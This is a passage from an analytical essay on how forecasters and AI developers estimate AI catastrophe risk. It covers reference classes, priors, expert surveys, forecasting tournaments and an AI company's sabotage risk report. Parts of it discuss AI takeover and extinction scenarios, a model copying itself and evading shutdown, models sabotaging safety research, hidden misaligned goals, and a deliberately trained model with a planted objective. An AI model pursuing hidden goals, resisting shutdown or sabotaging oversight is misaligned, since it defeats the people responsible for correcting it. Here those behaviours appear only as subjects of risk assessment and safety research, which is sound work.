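Later events have not settled the matter. Hanson and Yudkowsky discussed two routes to machine intelligence, hand-coding and copying human brains, whereas developers built today's leading systems by training neural networks. The forum thread *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* counts Hanson's admiration for Cyc, a vast hand-coded store of knowledge, against him. But a wrong guess about how people would build AI is weak evidence of a wrong guess about who would gain from it.

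### What people mean by "the outside view"

Hanson's comparison is often called an outside view, which gives it the authority of research on essays and construction projects. In *Taboo “Outside View”*, the AI forecaster Kokotajlo (2021) objects to using the label to claim that authority, and lists what people in AI safety circles describe as taking the outside view. The term originally meant counting how often similar events happened, but people also use it for extending a trend, averaging several methods, deferring to a crowd, correcting for a suspected bias, or distrusting a claim because it sounds like science fiction. One model of AI timelines appears on both his list of outside views and his list of inside views.

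Kokotajlo thinks all of these methods have their uses, but that evidence for one does not support the rest. For example, studies showing that people plan better when they check how earlier projects went are not evidence for doubling a forecast on a hunch that forecasters are too hasty. He guesses that only about 20% of uses of the term involve a reference class, and recommends replacing it with more exact names. By his definitions, Hanson and Yudkowsky were both using analogy, which is less strict than using a reference class because the cases can be few and the resemblance loose.

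The narrower claim, that these methods need separate justification, is hard to dispute, but the proposal to ban the term "outside view" is more doubtful. One reviewer replied that people also misuse "truth" and "entropy", and that asking a speaker to be specific would be enough. Another reader agreed that the term had made Hanson's argument seem stronger than it was, but still found it useful for distinguishing between reasoning from patterns and reasoning about mechanisms. Kokotajlo called the milder advice sensible but still supported the ban.

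The term "prior" can be just as unclear about where an estimate comes from. Kokotajlo has heard people call an event unlikely "on priors" when they had only an intuition. This is another reason for assessments that separate base rates from case-specific evidence to name the source of the prior.

### Counting extinctions

One way to respond to Yudkowsky's complaint about reference class tennis is to estimate the risk from each reference class and compare the results. Freitas-Groff does roughly this in *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* for the risk that superhuman artificial general intelligence (AGI) causes human extinction. For each class, Freitas-Groff pools several estimates using two kinds of weighted average. The results over 50 years are as follows.

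| Reference class | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Species wiped out by a newly intelligent or invasive species | 6.69% | 0.524% | 13 |
| Threatening inventions | 3.94% | 2.78% | 1.4 |
| Serious defects in products | 2.29% | 0.0645% | 36 |
| Known extinction threats, such as asteroids | 0.00539% | 0.000365% | 15 |
| All classes together | 3.75% | 0.0322% | 116 |

The choice of reference class matters most. Comparing AGI with a new species gives an arithmetic mean risk over 1,200 times as high as comparing it with asteroids and similar threats.

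Choices within a class matter almost as much. Half of all species of megafauna (large animals) died out soon after humans arrived, which suggests a rate of 50%. But Freitas-Groff knows of no other great ape that caused extinctions, so averaging the rate over all eight great ape species gives 6.25%. Averaging it over about 450 primate species gives 0.11%. These estimates use the same data but differ in whether they treat AGI as resembling humans in particular or clever primates in general, and the fossil record can't show which resemblance is closer.

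The figures for inventions depend on the prior distribution chosen before any cases are counted. No invention has caused human extinction, so the raw frequency is zero. Freitas-Groff starts from a Beta(0.5, 0.5) distribution, which carries as much weight as one observation. After n inventions without an extinction, it gives a risk of 0.5/(n + 1). About 80 such inventions would give 0.6%, and seven would give 6%, close to the two ends of the published range. Starting from a uniform prior would roughly double both. The close agreement between the two means in this row therefore reflects shared assumptions more than good data.

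Very low estimates reduce the geometric mean much more than the arithmetic mean. For estimates of 10% and 0.001%, the arithmetic mean is 5%, almost all of it from the higher estimate, while the geometric mean is about 0.1%. Freitas-Groff computes the geometric mean on odds, which is equivalent to averaging the log-odds. Adding a third estimate of one in a billion lowers the arithmetic mean only to 3.3%, but lowers the geometric mean a hundredfold, to 0.001%. An estimate of zero would make the geometric mean zero, so Freitas-Groff replaces zeros with the next-lowest value.

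The right way to average the rates from different reference classes depends on how an analyst interprets the classes. An analyst may believe that one class gives the true rate without knowing which. If 10% and 0.001% are equally likely to be the true rate, the risk is about 5%, which is their arithmetic mean. If the analyst instead treats each class as a noisy estimate of a single rate, with errors that multiply it up or down, the geometric mean makes more sense. The first interpretation seems closer for AGI, since people who compare it with a new species and people who compare it with an asteroid disagree about what kind of thing it is. That favours the arithmetic mean, which is higher, but only for someone who finds the high-rate classes credible.

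Across all classes together, the averages differ by about 21 decibans. The clean audit in the earlier example contributed −10.9 decibans, so changing the averaging rule can shift a judgment almost as much as two such audits.

Some of the published figures must be wrong. For current AI systems, the geometric mean is listed as 0.139%, which is impossible because the highest estimate is 0.104% and an average cannot exceed the largest number in it. Freitas-Groff describes the document as rough, and it is more useful for seeing how the method works than as a source of risk estimates.

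Freitas-Groff responds to the charge of "reference class tennis", in which each side picks the comparison that suits its conclusion, by arguing that some classes are more plausible than others and that listing them shows which ones a person needs to reach a high or low estimate. On these figures, anyone who puts the risk above a few percent is probably relying on what happened to other species, or on something other than a base rate.

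### A prior without a close comparison

*Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (Davidson, 2021) uses reference classes more indirectly. The report, written for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, is about when AGI will arrive, not whether it will do harm. Davidson imagines someone who went into isolation in 1956, when AI research began, and has since learned only how much effort went into the field and that nobody had built AGI by the end of 2020.

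The simplest approach treats each year as a trial that might have produced AGI. After 64 failures, the rule behind the (n + 1)/(n + 2) formula gives a 1 in 66 chance of success in the next year, and a 20% chance by the end of 2036. But the same rule gives a 50% chance that researchers would build AGI in their first year. Davidson considers this absurd and replaces the 50% with a more sensible "first-trial probability".

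Davidson uses four loose reference classes to help set a starting estimate of the annual chance that AGI is developed. Ambitious goals of serious scientific fields suggest anything from 1 in 300 to 1 in 50. The rarity of inventions that transform society suggests less than 1 in 130. Notable mathematical conjectures are resolved at a rate of about 1 in 170 a year. The estimate also has to stay below about 1 in 100, or the same method would predict too many breakthroughs in other fields. Davidson calls all these arguments fairly weak and settles on about 1 in 300.

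With that starting point and Davidson's preferred resilience, the chance of success after n failures is 1/(300 + n). After 64 failures it is 1/364, and the chance of AGI by 2036 is 4%. Counting trials by researchers' work raises the estimate to 8%, and counting them by computing power raises it to 15%, because both were growing quickly. Davidson gives each of the three versions 30% weight, leaves 10% for AGI being impossible, and arrives at about 8%, with a plausible range of 1% to 18%.

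Davidson sets resilience by choosing a number of "virtual successes", the parameter *a* in the Beta distribution. Suppose the first-trial probability is 1 in 100 and 50 years pass without success. The estimate falls to 1 in 600 with 0.1 virtual successes, 1 in 150 with one, and 1 in 105 with ten. Davidson considers the first drop too large and the last too small. The number of virtual successes affects the forecast for 2036 much less than the first-trial probability does.

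This model already comes close to separating the prior from the evidence, so it can show where people disagree, which the final 8% cannot. One person might start at 1 in 1,000 and another at 1 in 50. Sixty-four years of failure had a probability of 94% on the first person's view and 43% on the second's, a likelihood ratio of only 2.2. Yet their chances of AGI by 2036 are 1.5% and 12%. They disagree mostly about how hard AGI looked in 1956, so pointing to the decades of failure will do little to reconcile them.

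A commenter on the explanatory post *Grokking Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* calls the approach useless because research has no clear "first trial" to which one could sensibly assign a probability. Davidson responds that the trials need not be literal, since the model can be read simply as a spread of beliefs about how much total effort AGI will take. That answers the objection to the model's form, but its inputs are still matters of judgment, as Davidson says repeatedly. The 8% also leaves out evidence about what AI systems can do. Anyone using it now would have to account for AI progress since 2021, which could easily outweigh such a weak prior.

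### Whether anyone should give a number

Freitas-Groff and Davidson accept shaky inputs because they think a rough prior is better than none. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor disagree, at least for governments. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they argue that a forecaster can persuade a sceptic in only a few ways, and that none of them works for forecasts of human extinction caused by AI.

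Insurers can estimate a driver's risk from past accidents among similar drivers, but there is no such record for extinction by AI. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that this difference is a matter of degree, since no event has one correct reference class (as Hájek argues for probability in general). Still, they say, extinct species and industrial revolutions provide no evidence about whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. Astronomers can estimate the risk from huge asteroids because they have seen thousands of small impacts and understand the physics that links small impacts to large ones. AI has no equivalent theory, so forecasters must rely on their own judgment, and estimates from informed people differ by a factor of a hundred or more.

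Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a good track record, which might otherwise justify trusting someone's judgment, cannot show skill at judging very rare events. They imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of everything, except that one never gives a probability below 1%. Telling them apart would take about 100 million forecasts under the logarithmic score and about a trillion under the Brier score, two standard ways of grading forecasts.

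Those totals depend heavily on the set-up, in which the two forecasters answer different questions and only 1 question in 100 concerns an event with a probability below 1%. If both answered the same questions, all about events that rare, roughly a thousand questions would be enough under the logarithmic score. So researchers could detect this bias if they looked for it, but the part of the objection about AI still stands because they could not easily show that skill with other rare events carries over to it.

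Narayanan and Kapoor largely agree with the writer Scott Alexander, who defends assigning probabilities to one-off events. Their objection to basing policy on these probabilities is political as well as statistical. They argue that a government that restricts what people may do owes them reasons, and that a forecaster's feeling that the risk is 10% is a poor one. If billions of lives are at stake, even a made-up estimate of 1% seems to justify drastic measures.

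The argument for subjective probabilities is that a government has to act with or without them. Suppose a restriction costs 1 unit and would halve the chance of a catastrophe costing 1,000 units. Its expected benefit exceeds its cost if the chance of catastrophe is above 0.2%. A minister who weighs costs this way and rejects the restriction is implicitly treating the chance as lower than that, and writing the estimate down lets other people challenge it.

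Narayanan and Kapoor themselves make judgments about probabilities they consider unknowable. They say that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk, which compares the risk with restrictions to the risk without them. A reader of the essay objected that uncertainty applies in both directions. Narayanan and Kapoor also say that a 15% chance of doom is about a thousand times higher than they would call optimistic, which puts their threshold for optimism near 0.015%.

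The need to act on some probability does not justify the estimates that Narayanan and Kapoor criticise, because it gives no reason to prefer one forecaster's estimate to another's. A minister could instead look for policies that make sense across the whole range of estimates, which is close to what Narayanan and Kapoor recommend.

They also want forecasters to explain their method and evidence clearly, which separating the prior from the evidence would help them do. For many extinction forecasts, an honest separation might show a prior based on intuition rather than past cases, and almost no evidence with a known likelihood ratio. Readers could then see that the dispute is over whether any number is warranted. The objection is weaker for a narrower question, such as whether a particular model will sabotage its tasks, because evaluators can watch the model work and count how often it does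 so.

### Belief and plausibility

An expert with little evidence could also say so directly. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026) proposes a way to do this with Dempster-Shafer theory, an established alternative to probability. Lohn, a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, illustrates it with a die. Suppose you have seen three of its six sides, and one has a star while two are blank. At least one of the six sides has a star, so your Belief in rolling a star is 1/6. Up to four sides might have one, so the Plausibility of rolling a star is 4/6. If you had to give a probability, you might say 1/3, the share of stars among the sides you have seen.

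For AI risk, Lohn suggests asking experts for three numbers that add up to one: certainty that a catastrophe will happen (C), certainty that it won't (N), and ignorance. Belief is C, Plausibility is 1 − N, and the implied probability is C/(C + N).

Two very different probabilities can then share the same Belief. Lohn takes estimates of AI extinction risk from two groups of forecasters, sceptical (0.1%) and concerned (25%).

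| | Certain it will happen | Certain it won't | Ignorance | Implied probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.0005 | 0.4995 | 0.5 | 0.1% |
| Concerned | 0.0005 | 0.0015 | 0.998 | 25% |

On these invented figures, both groups see equally little evidence for a catastrophe. The sceptics think they have good evidence against one, while the concerned group thinks nobody knows much either way. Debating the evidence for a catastrophe would therefore not address their disagreement.

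The ignorance figure conveys some of the same information as resilience, since an expert who reports 99.8% ignorance should change their estimate a lot when good evidence arrives. But converting the expert's view to a probability discards that information, turning two very small amounts of certainty into a 25% that looks confident.

Combining experts' judgments is harder. If one expert is 15% certain of catastrophe and another is 20% certain, the result depends on what the remaining 85% and 80% represent. If they represent ignorance, the combined Belief is 32%. If they represent certainty that no catastrophe will happen, Dempster's rule for combining the judgments gives 4.2%, while Yager's rule gives a Belief of 3% and a Plausibility of 32%. When neither expert expresses ignorance, Dempster's rule is the formula Thorn uses to combine two reference classes, so the combined estimate can be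 lower than either expert's even if both consider the risk unusually high. Lohn concedes that no rule suits every case, that some give paradoxical results, and that experts may be no better at estimating Belief than probability. The proposal is mainly meant to make communication clearer, but Lohn offers no test of whether it does.

Lohn's method also does not separate a prior from case-specific evidence. Lohn reports that the precedent of more intelligent species wiping out less intelligent ones swayed the concerned group, while the sceptics thought that sweeping changes tend to be slow. Both groups were appealing to past cases. In Lohn's three numbers, these appeals would appear as certainty for and against, and a reader could mistake a disagreement about reference classes for one about AI systems themselves. An overseer could avoid this by asking Lohn's questions twice, once about the past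 cases and once about what tests of the system have found.

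## What forecasting tournaments and expert surveys show

Forecasting tournaments give clearer results than arguments about which past cases resemble AI, which are seldom settled. Every tournament question has a deadline, and the organisers grade the forecasts once they know the answer. Much of what psychologists know about skilled forecasting comes from tournaments that the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity, which funds research for the US intelligence services, ran between 2011 and 2015. One competing team, the Good Judgment Project, recruited thousands of volunteers, picked out the 60 best after the first year and called them superforecasters.

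### A base rate first, then the case

In *Forecasting the Accuracy of Forecasters from Properties of Forecasting Rationales*, Karvetski, Meinel and colleagues (2022) give an example from a later tournament. Forecasters estimated the chance that North Korea would launch a medium-range or longer ballistic missile between 20 June and 30 September 2019. One reasoned that Kim Jong Un goes to great lengths to get attention when he feels ignored, while another noted that the last such launch had been in 2017. The second forecaster was taking the outside view, which superforecasters learn to use as their starting point.

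North Korea launched nothing larger than a short-range missile in the six quarters from January 2018 to June 2019, so the (n + 1)/(n + 2) rule gives a 7 in 8 chance of another quiet quarter and a 1 in 8 chance of a larger launch. The forecaster then adjusts for the short-range missile fired in May 2019. If such tests are twice as likely when a larger launch is coming as when it isn't, the odds rise from 1:7 to 2:7, or 22%. The base rate also depends heavily on the choice of reference class. Starting the count a year earlier adds four quarters that each had a larger launch, which raises the base rate from 1 in 8 to 5 in 12.

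In RAND's *Forecasting Best Practices*, forecaster Joseph Matveyenko says he begins with a historical base rate whatever the topic. For a mayoral election with ranked voting, he studied how votes had transferred in earlier ones. Chris Adams, another forecaster, similarly builds a baseline from whatever data exist, then asks why it might be wrong.

The Good Judgment Project tested whether a short course could improve people's forecasts. Each year it gave a randomly chosen group less than an hour of training and gave a control group none. It graded everyone with the Brier score, which is based on the squared gap between forecast and outcome, so lower is better. Among people who worked alone, those who took the course in probabilistic reasoning had Brier scores 10% better than the control group's in the first year. Over the next three years, the differences were 12%, 6% and 7%.

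Because the project assigned people at random, the training almost certainly caused the improvement, but it is much less clear which part of the training did. The course taught reference classes first, but it also covered updating on new evidence, averaging independent estimates and common biases. In the first year, another group took a different course on questioning assumptions, finding the main causes and imagining the best and worst cases. That course sounds more like training in the inside view, and it improved scores by 11%.

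In the fourth year, trained forecasters could tick boxes to show which of ten principles they had used. Forecasts with the reference-class box ticked were more accurate, while those with the "post-mortem" box ticked were less accurate, presumably because people write post-mortems after something has gone wrong, not because reviewing mistakes makes forecasts worse. Similarly, the reference-class forecasts could have been more accurate because people who look up base rates are probably careful in other ways too.

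### What forecasters write and what they do

Karvetski and colleagues distrusted the tick-boxes because people are poor at recalling how they reached a judgment. They trained a text classifier on 200 written explanations, half of which used a reference class, and applied it to two collections of forecasts. The first held 27,507 forecasts by 485 people the organisers hired online for a 2019 tournament, and the second held 69,263 from the Good Judgment Project.

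In both collections, people whose explanations contained more reference-class language were more accurate. The correlations were 0.18 in the first and 0.32 in the second, so this language accounts for roughly 3% and 10% of the variation in accuracy. Those figures are respectable for such a crude measure. The classifier relies on words such as "year", "average" and "last", and its scores had a correlation of only 0.52 with human ratings. It also gives higher scores to long explanations, which came from slightly better forecasters, but reference-class language predicted accuracy significantly better than length did.

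For the fourth year of the Good Judgment Project, Karvetski and colleagues could compare forecasters' written explanations with the boxes they ticked to report using a base rate. The two measures had a correlation of 0.29, and the ticked boxes predicted accuracy about half as well as the text did (0.15 against 0.33). So a forecaster's claim to have used a base rate was weak evidence that one appeared in the explanation. Even the text doesn't show what produced the forecast, because someone can settle on 20% by instinct and cite a base rate afterwards.

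A side experiment in the same year put forecasters in a position closer to that of an evaluator who has to report the split between prior and evidence. The project told some forecasters that it would judge them on how well their explanations followed the training guidelines, instead of on accuracy alone. Their explanations grew by about 21 words and, after adjusting for length, their use of reference-class language rose as much as it did with training or teamwork. But their accuracy rose by only 0.04 on the standardised scale, compared with 0.09 for training and 0.18 for teamwork.

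It is evidently easier to get people to write about base rates than to improve their forecasts. An AI evaluator required to fill in a box marked "prior" might write a good paragraph about earlier models but barely use it in the estimate.

### The existential-risk tournament

The questions in these tournaments usually had answers within a year. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a much harder one, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, with 80 superforecasters and 89 experts in fields related to existential risk. From June to October they forecast dangers as far ahead as 2100, exchanged reasons in teams, and could win prizes for explanations that improved other people's forecasts.

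Nobody can grade a forecast for 2100 yet, so for distant questions the institute asked participants to predict one another's answers and paid those who came closest. The people who did this best gave lower estimates of every risk. This is weak evidence for optimism, because the superforecasters' advantage came from predicting other superforecasters, a small community whose members had often discussed forecasts before.

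The table below gives the median answers, most of them from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. "Catastrophe" means the death of at least a tenth of humanity, and the experts in the last row are the AI specialists.

| By 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 9% | 20% |
| Human extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% |
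| Human extinction caused by AI | 0.38% | 3% |

*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that months of argument barely changed either side's forecasts.

Different expectations about whether AGI will arrive appear to explain only a small part of the gap between the two groups. A survey after the tournament asked for the risk of extinction by 2100 on the assumption that AGI arrives by 2070. Among those who replied, the superforecasters' median rose from 0.225% to 1% under that assumption, and the AI experts' rose from 2% to 6%. The experts' median went from about nine times the superforecasters' to six times. In decibans, the gap shrank from 9.6 to 8.0, or by about a sixth. That fraction is only a rough estimate, because the medians come from small groups (fewer than 25 experts) and the wording of the questions differed slightly.

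Participants who gave high risk estimates for AI also tended to give high estimates for engineered pathogens and nuclear weapons. A general belief about how fragile civilisation is could explain this, as could a personal habit of using larger or smaller numbers, but evidence about AI can't easily explain it.

The second possibility is plausible. In a separate survey of the public, the median estimate of extinction risk was 5% when people answered in percentages, and 1 in 15 million when they answered in odds after seeing examples of very unlikely events. An employee of the institute expected the effect to be weaker for superforecasters and experts, who are more used to small probabilities, but added that hardly anyone has studied how people forecast very unlikely events. Stating the prior to two digits, as 0.38%, may therefore overstate its precision.

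The experts were also an unusual sample. About 42% had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, where concern about AI is common, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Half of the experts dropped out, as did a fifth of the superforecasters.

### Sceptics and concerned experts

The institute suspected that the AI question had received too little attention among so many others. In April and May 2023, it recruited eleven people who thought AI posed little existential risk, nine of them superforecasters, and eleven experts who were worried about it. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues describe the project in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. The sceptics spent a median of 80 hours on it over eight weeks, and the concerned group spent 31.

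At the start, the median sceptic put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 0.10%, and the median concerned participant put it at 25%. At the end, the figures were 0.12% and 20%. The remaining gap was 23 decibans, about the combined weight of evidence from two of the clean audits described earlier. The debate accounted for little of the small change. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them credited the attention that AI risk had begun to receive from policymakers and the public after the release of GPT-4.

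The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* traces much of the dispute between sceptics and the concerned group to their different starting points, which Lohn also reports. The sceptics started from how slowly the world usually changes, and the concerned group from what has happened to less intelligent species. The arrival of powerful AI was not the main source of disagreement, since the sceptics gave it a 90% chance by 2100 and the concerned group 88%. Nor was misunderstanding, since each group could summarise the other's arguments well.

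These starting points led to very different expectations about timing. The concerned group's median estimate for when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450. When the question covered the next thousand years and a wider set of bad outcomes, such as a collapse in human well-being, the concerned group gave a probability of 40% and the sceptics 30%, a gap of only about 2 decibans. Because the institute changed the time horizon and the outcomes together, nobody can tell how much each change contributed to the smaller gap.

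To measure how much of the gap came from evidence that the two sides expected to see, the institute asked participants to look for questions that would be settled by 2030 and would change their estimates most. One of the best questions was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down. Learning the answer would narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to an expected 21.5, or by about 5%.

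The other 95% did not necessarily come from the prior. Rosenberg and colleagues use two sets of figures to show how informative the better questions were, and these figures also show the problem with that inference.

| | Concerned participant | Sceptic |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of catastrophe now | 25% | 1% |
| Chance that the event happens | 20% | 20% |
| Chance of catastrophe if it happens | 6.2% | 3.37% |
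| Chance of catastrophe if it does not | 29.7% | 0.41% |

The two participants have different events in mind, but this example treats them as the same one. If the event happens, the gap between the participants falls from 24 points to less than 3. If it doesn't, the gap grows to about 29. With a 20% chance that it happens and an 80% chance that it doesn't, the average gap is 24 points, the same as today.

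A consistent forecaster can't expect new evidence to change their forecast on average. So if two people agree on how likely an event is, they can't expect learning whether it happens to bring their forecasts closer, unless it might make them swap sides. The expected narrowing can be zero even for evidence that would settle most of their disagreement. The institute similarly argues that people who knew of a question likely to reduce their disagreement would already disagree less.

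The conditional forecasts are more useful than the 5% figure because they imply likelihood ratios. By Bayes' rule, the concerned participant must think the event has a 5% chance of happening if the world is headed for catastrophe and a 25% chance otherwise, a ratio of 1/5. The sceptic's figures are about 67% and 20%, a ratio of 3.4. Each has, in effect, recorded a prior and how much a piece of evidence should change it, before that evidence exists. An overseer could ask evaluators to do the same before an audit, which would make it harder to explain away an awkward result.

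The two groups also differed in which questions they found most informative. For the concerned participants, these were mostly about progress in making AI systems share human goals, while for the sceptics they were about lethal technologies and AI systems visibly seeking power. For both groups, one of the most informative questions was whether their own peers would change their minds. Following peers is reasonable if they know something new, but if everyone in a group waits for the others, the group can ignore good evidence for a long time.

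### How the near-term AI forecasts turned out

When the Forecasting Research Institute published *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, 38 of the 2022 tournament's 172 questions had answers. Both groups had badly underestimated AI progress. The table shows the probability each group gave to the actual results on three tests of language models and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the Olympiad in July 2025.

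| | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

If we treat each group as a single forecaster, the experts gave these four outcomes 2.2 to 3.7 times the probability that the superforecasters did. If the outcomes were independent, the ratios would multiply to about 65, or 18 decibans in favour of the experts' view of AI progress. But the same advances in language models led to all four, so the true weight of the evidence is somewhere between 18 decibans and the 5 or so that a single question provides.

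The other results favor base rates, although this one seems to count against them because superforecasters are the people best known for using them. Over all 38 questions, individual forecasters failed to beat two mechanical rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. Both rules are outside views of the simplest kind, and they did well partly because many questions concerned rare events or things that change slowly. The median forecast of the whole crowd was considerably better than individual forecasts, but it still did not beat the trend rule.

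The "no change" rule would have failed on the AI benchmarks, where scores rose quickly. The problem was probably the choice of reference class. Several teams cited earlier failed predictions of imminent AGI, and one superforecaster recalled that many colleagues saw the latest progress as the same hype that had led to past disappointments. Those failures are a fair base rate for judging AI promises, but a poor one for predicting the scores of language models that were improving every year.

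Forecasts on the Olympiad question could vary widely with the choice of reference class. After n failed years, Laplace's rule of succession gives a chance of m/(n + m + 1) of at least one success in the next m years. In late 2022, three contests remained before the end of 2025. Someone who counted every year since AI research began in 1956 had 66 failures and would have put the chance of a gold at 3/70, or 4%. Someone who counted only the last two years as serious attempts would have put it at 3/6, or 50%. Both base rates come from the same history, and the superforecasters' 2.3% is below both. The choice of reference class is a plausible but unproven explanation for their forecast, which the institute could now check if forecasters had reported their reference classes along with their probabilities.

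The experts' optimism about technology made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the superforecasters had forecast 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million. Overall, the two groups were about equally accurate.

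Accuracy on the short-term questions also had almost no correlation with beliefs about long-term risk, so the results do not show whose estimate for 2100 to trust. But they are relevant to some of those estimates. A superforecaster who put the risk of extinction at 0.225%, or 1% if AGI arrived by 2070, should move towards 1% on learning that AI is advancing faster than expected. The benchmark results alone would not justify going higher, because the 1% already accounts for early AGI. More of the questions resolve in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will agree by then that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave that a 1% chance and the experts 9%.

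### Asking for the baseline and the change separately

In its later work on biological risk, the Forecasting Research Institute asked participants for two estimates from the start. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters. They estimated the chance of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people, first as a baseline and then assuming that large language models had reached certain levels of ability, such as matching a leading team of virologists on a test of solving laboratory problems. The median expert gave a baseline of 0.3% a year, and 1.5% if models had these abilities. The forecasts were for 2028, and participants also said how various safeguards would change them, according to the institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of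 safeguards*.

An overseer can combine these figures with a test of a particular model. For example, the overseer might put the risk at 0.3% if no model has the abilities, and at 1.5% if this model has them and its developer releases it. Before testing, the overseer thinks there is a 25% chance that the model has the abilities. The model then passes a test that 90% of models with the abilities would pass, as would 10% of models without them. The likelihood ratio is 9, so the odds that the model has the abilities rise from 1:3 to 3:1, which is a probability of 75%.

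| | Chance that the model has the abilities | Annual risk |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0% | 0.3% |
| Before the test | 25% | 0.6% |
| After the high score | 75% | 1.2% |
| If the overseer were certain | 100% | 1.5% |

The final 1.2% consists of 0.3 points from the baseline, 0.3 points from the prior about this model and 0.6 points from the test. Readers who can see how the estimate was built can correct it, which they couldn't do from the total alone. If the test turns out to be flawed, the estimate falls to 0.6%. If the test is sound but the overseer thinks the abilities would only double the risk, the estimate is about 0.5%.

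The step from 0.3% to 1.5% multiplies the odds by about 5, or 7 decibans. It reflects the experts' belief that the new abilities would make the world more dangerous, whereas the step that the test produces reflects evidence about a fixed fact. A developer could undo the added danger by removing the abilities, but discrediting the test would change only the overseer's estimate.

The baseline needs the same care as any other prior, because some experts may have already allowed for advances in AI when they gave 0.3%. If so, the risk without those advances is lower, and the abilities would multiply it by more than five. The higher figure rests entirely on expert judgment, since there has been no epidemic of this kind to calibrate it against.

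*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) reports a randomised trial that the research group Active Site ran with 153 novices in a real laboratory. Help from language models made no significant difference to whether the novices completed a core set of tasks. The Forecasting Research Institute had asked forecasters to predict the trial's results. According to the institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?*, superforecasters came closer than specialists in biosecurity or virology, the reverse of what happened with the AI benchmarks. A habit of expecting small effects may have helped superforecasters more in this case.

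Most forecasters then slightly lowered their estimates of a large outbreak in 2028, and their answers moved much closer together. This did not happen in the 2022 tournament. A concrete result may persuade people when months of argument do not, but these forecasters also saw one another's estimates, which can make a group's answers converge without any new evidence. They were also cautious about how much to infer from such trials. If a future trial found that AI made novices five times as successful, they thought the risk of an outbreak would be only twice as high.

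*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) divides the risk into smaller pieces. Modellers describe a scenario, such as a ransomware attack, by the number of attackers, how often each one tries, the chance that each necessary tactic works, and the damage from a successful attack. They first estimate a baseline for these factors, using attackers who make little or no use of AI. Experts then estimate how each factor would change if AI reached a given score on a chosen benchmark. Finally, a computer repeatedly draws random values from the experts' ranges to produce a spread of estimates for the total risk.

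This makes it easier to see where AI matters. The earlier paper *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) gives the example of attackers who can rarely work through a large codebase without a language model. If that is what limits them, a test of how well a model works through large codebases is far more diagnostic than a test of something attackers can already do.

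The drawback is that small disagreements multiply. If one person's estimate is 1.8 times another's on each of four factors, their totals differ about tenfold. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) applied the method to nine kinds of cyberattack and, for ransomware against small and medium-sized firms, compared human experts with language models playing the part of experts. The humans expected much larger increases in total risk, in some cases more than ten times as large. The researchers warn against reading any of their results as forecasts. Still, a reader can tell that this disagreement is about how much risk AI adds, and can accept the baseline while doubting the estimates of AI's effect.

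Experts have to supply many of the numbers for now because AI-assisted attacks have little precedent, according to *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, which notes that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission also uses expert judgment to estimate the risks of nuclear power plants. The paper argues that benchmarks and experiments should inform the models more directly in future, which would leave less to the experts. Active Site's trial could inform one step of a biological scenario in this way, but someone would still have to judge how much that step matters, as the forecasters did when they estimated that a fivefold gain in the laboratory would mean a twofold rise in risk.

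## How AI company risk reports separate prior expectations from test results

In February 2026, the AI developer Anthropic explained in its *Sabotage Risk Report* why it thought its model Claude Opus 4.6 was unlikely to contribute to a catastrophe through its own actions. It rated the risk "very low but not negligible". Sabotage here means a model using its access inside an organisation to tamper with systems or decisions in a way that makes a later catastrophe more likely, for instance by altering safety research results. Much of the report's argument gives a prior expectation first and then the evidence.

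### Three claims about hidden goals

The argument is mainly about "dangerous coherent misaligned goals", which are harmful goals that a model pursues across many situations while trying to keep people from noticing. Anthropic makes three claims about them and considers none sufficient alone.

| Claim | Anthropic's wording | Role in Bayes' rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Prior expectations | Models trained by current methods are "relatively unlikely" to have such goals | Prior |
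| 2. Alignment assessment | The assessment found "no evidence" of them in Opus 4.6 | Evidence |
| 3. Inability to hide them | Opus 4.6 is "very unlikely" to be capable of hiding them from the assessment | How diagnostic the evidence is |

Anthropic bases its prior partly on experience with its earlier models, including Opus 4.5, which people had used widely without seeing signs of such goals. It considers Opus 4.6 similar enough for that evidence to apply. It also argues that its training tasks are too narrow to reward seeking power. Its researchers had also tried to produce misaligned models on purpose and found it hard to make one that was consistent or subtle. In one project, the model readily confessed its planted objective until they trained it further not to.

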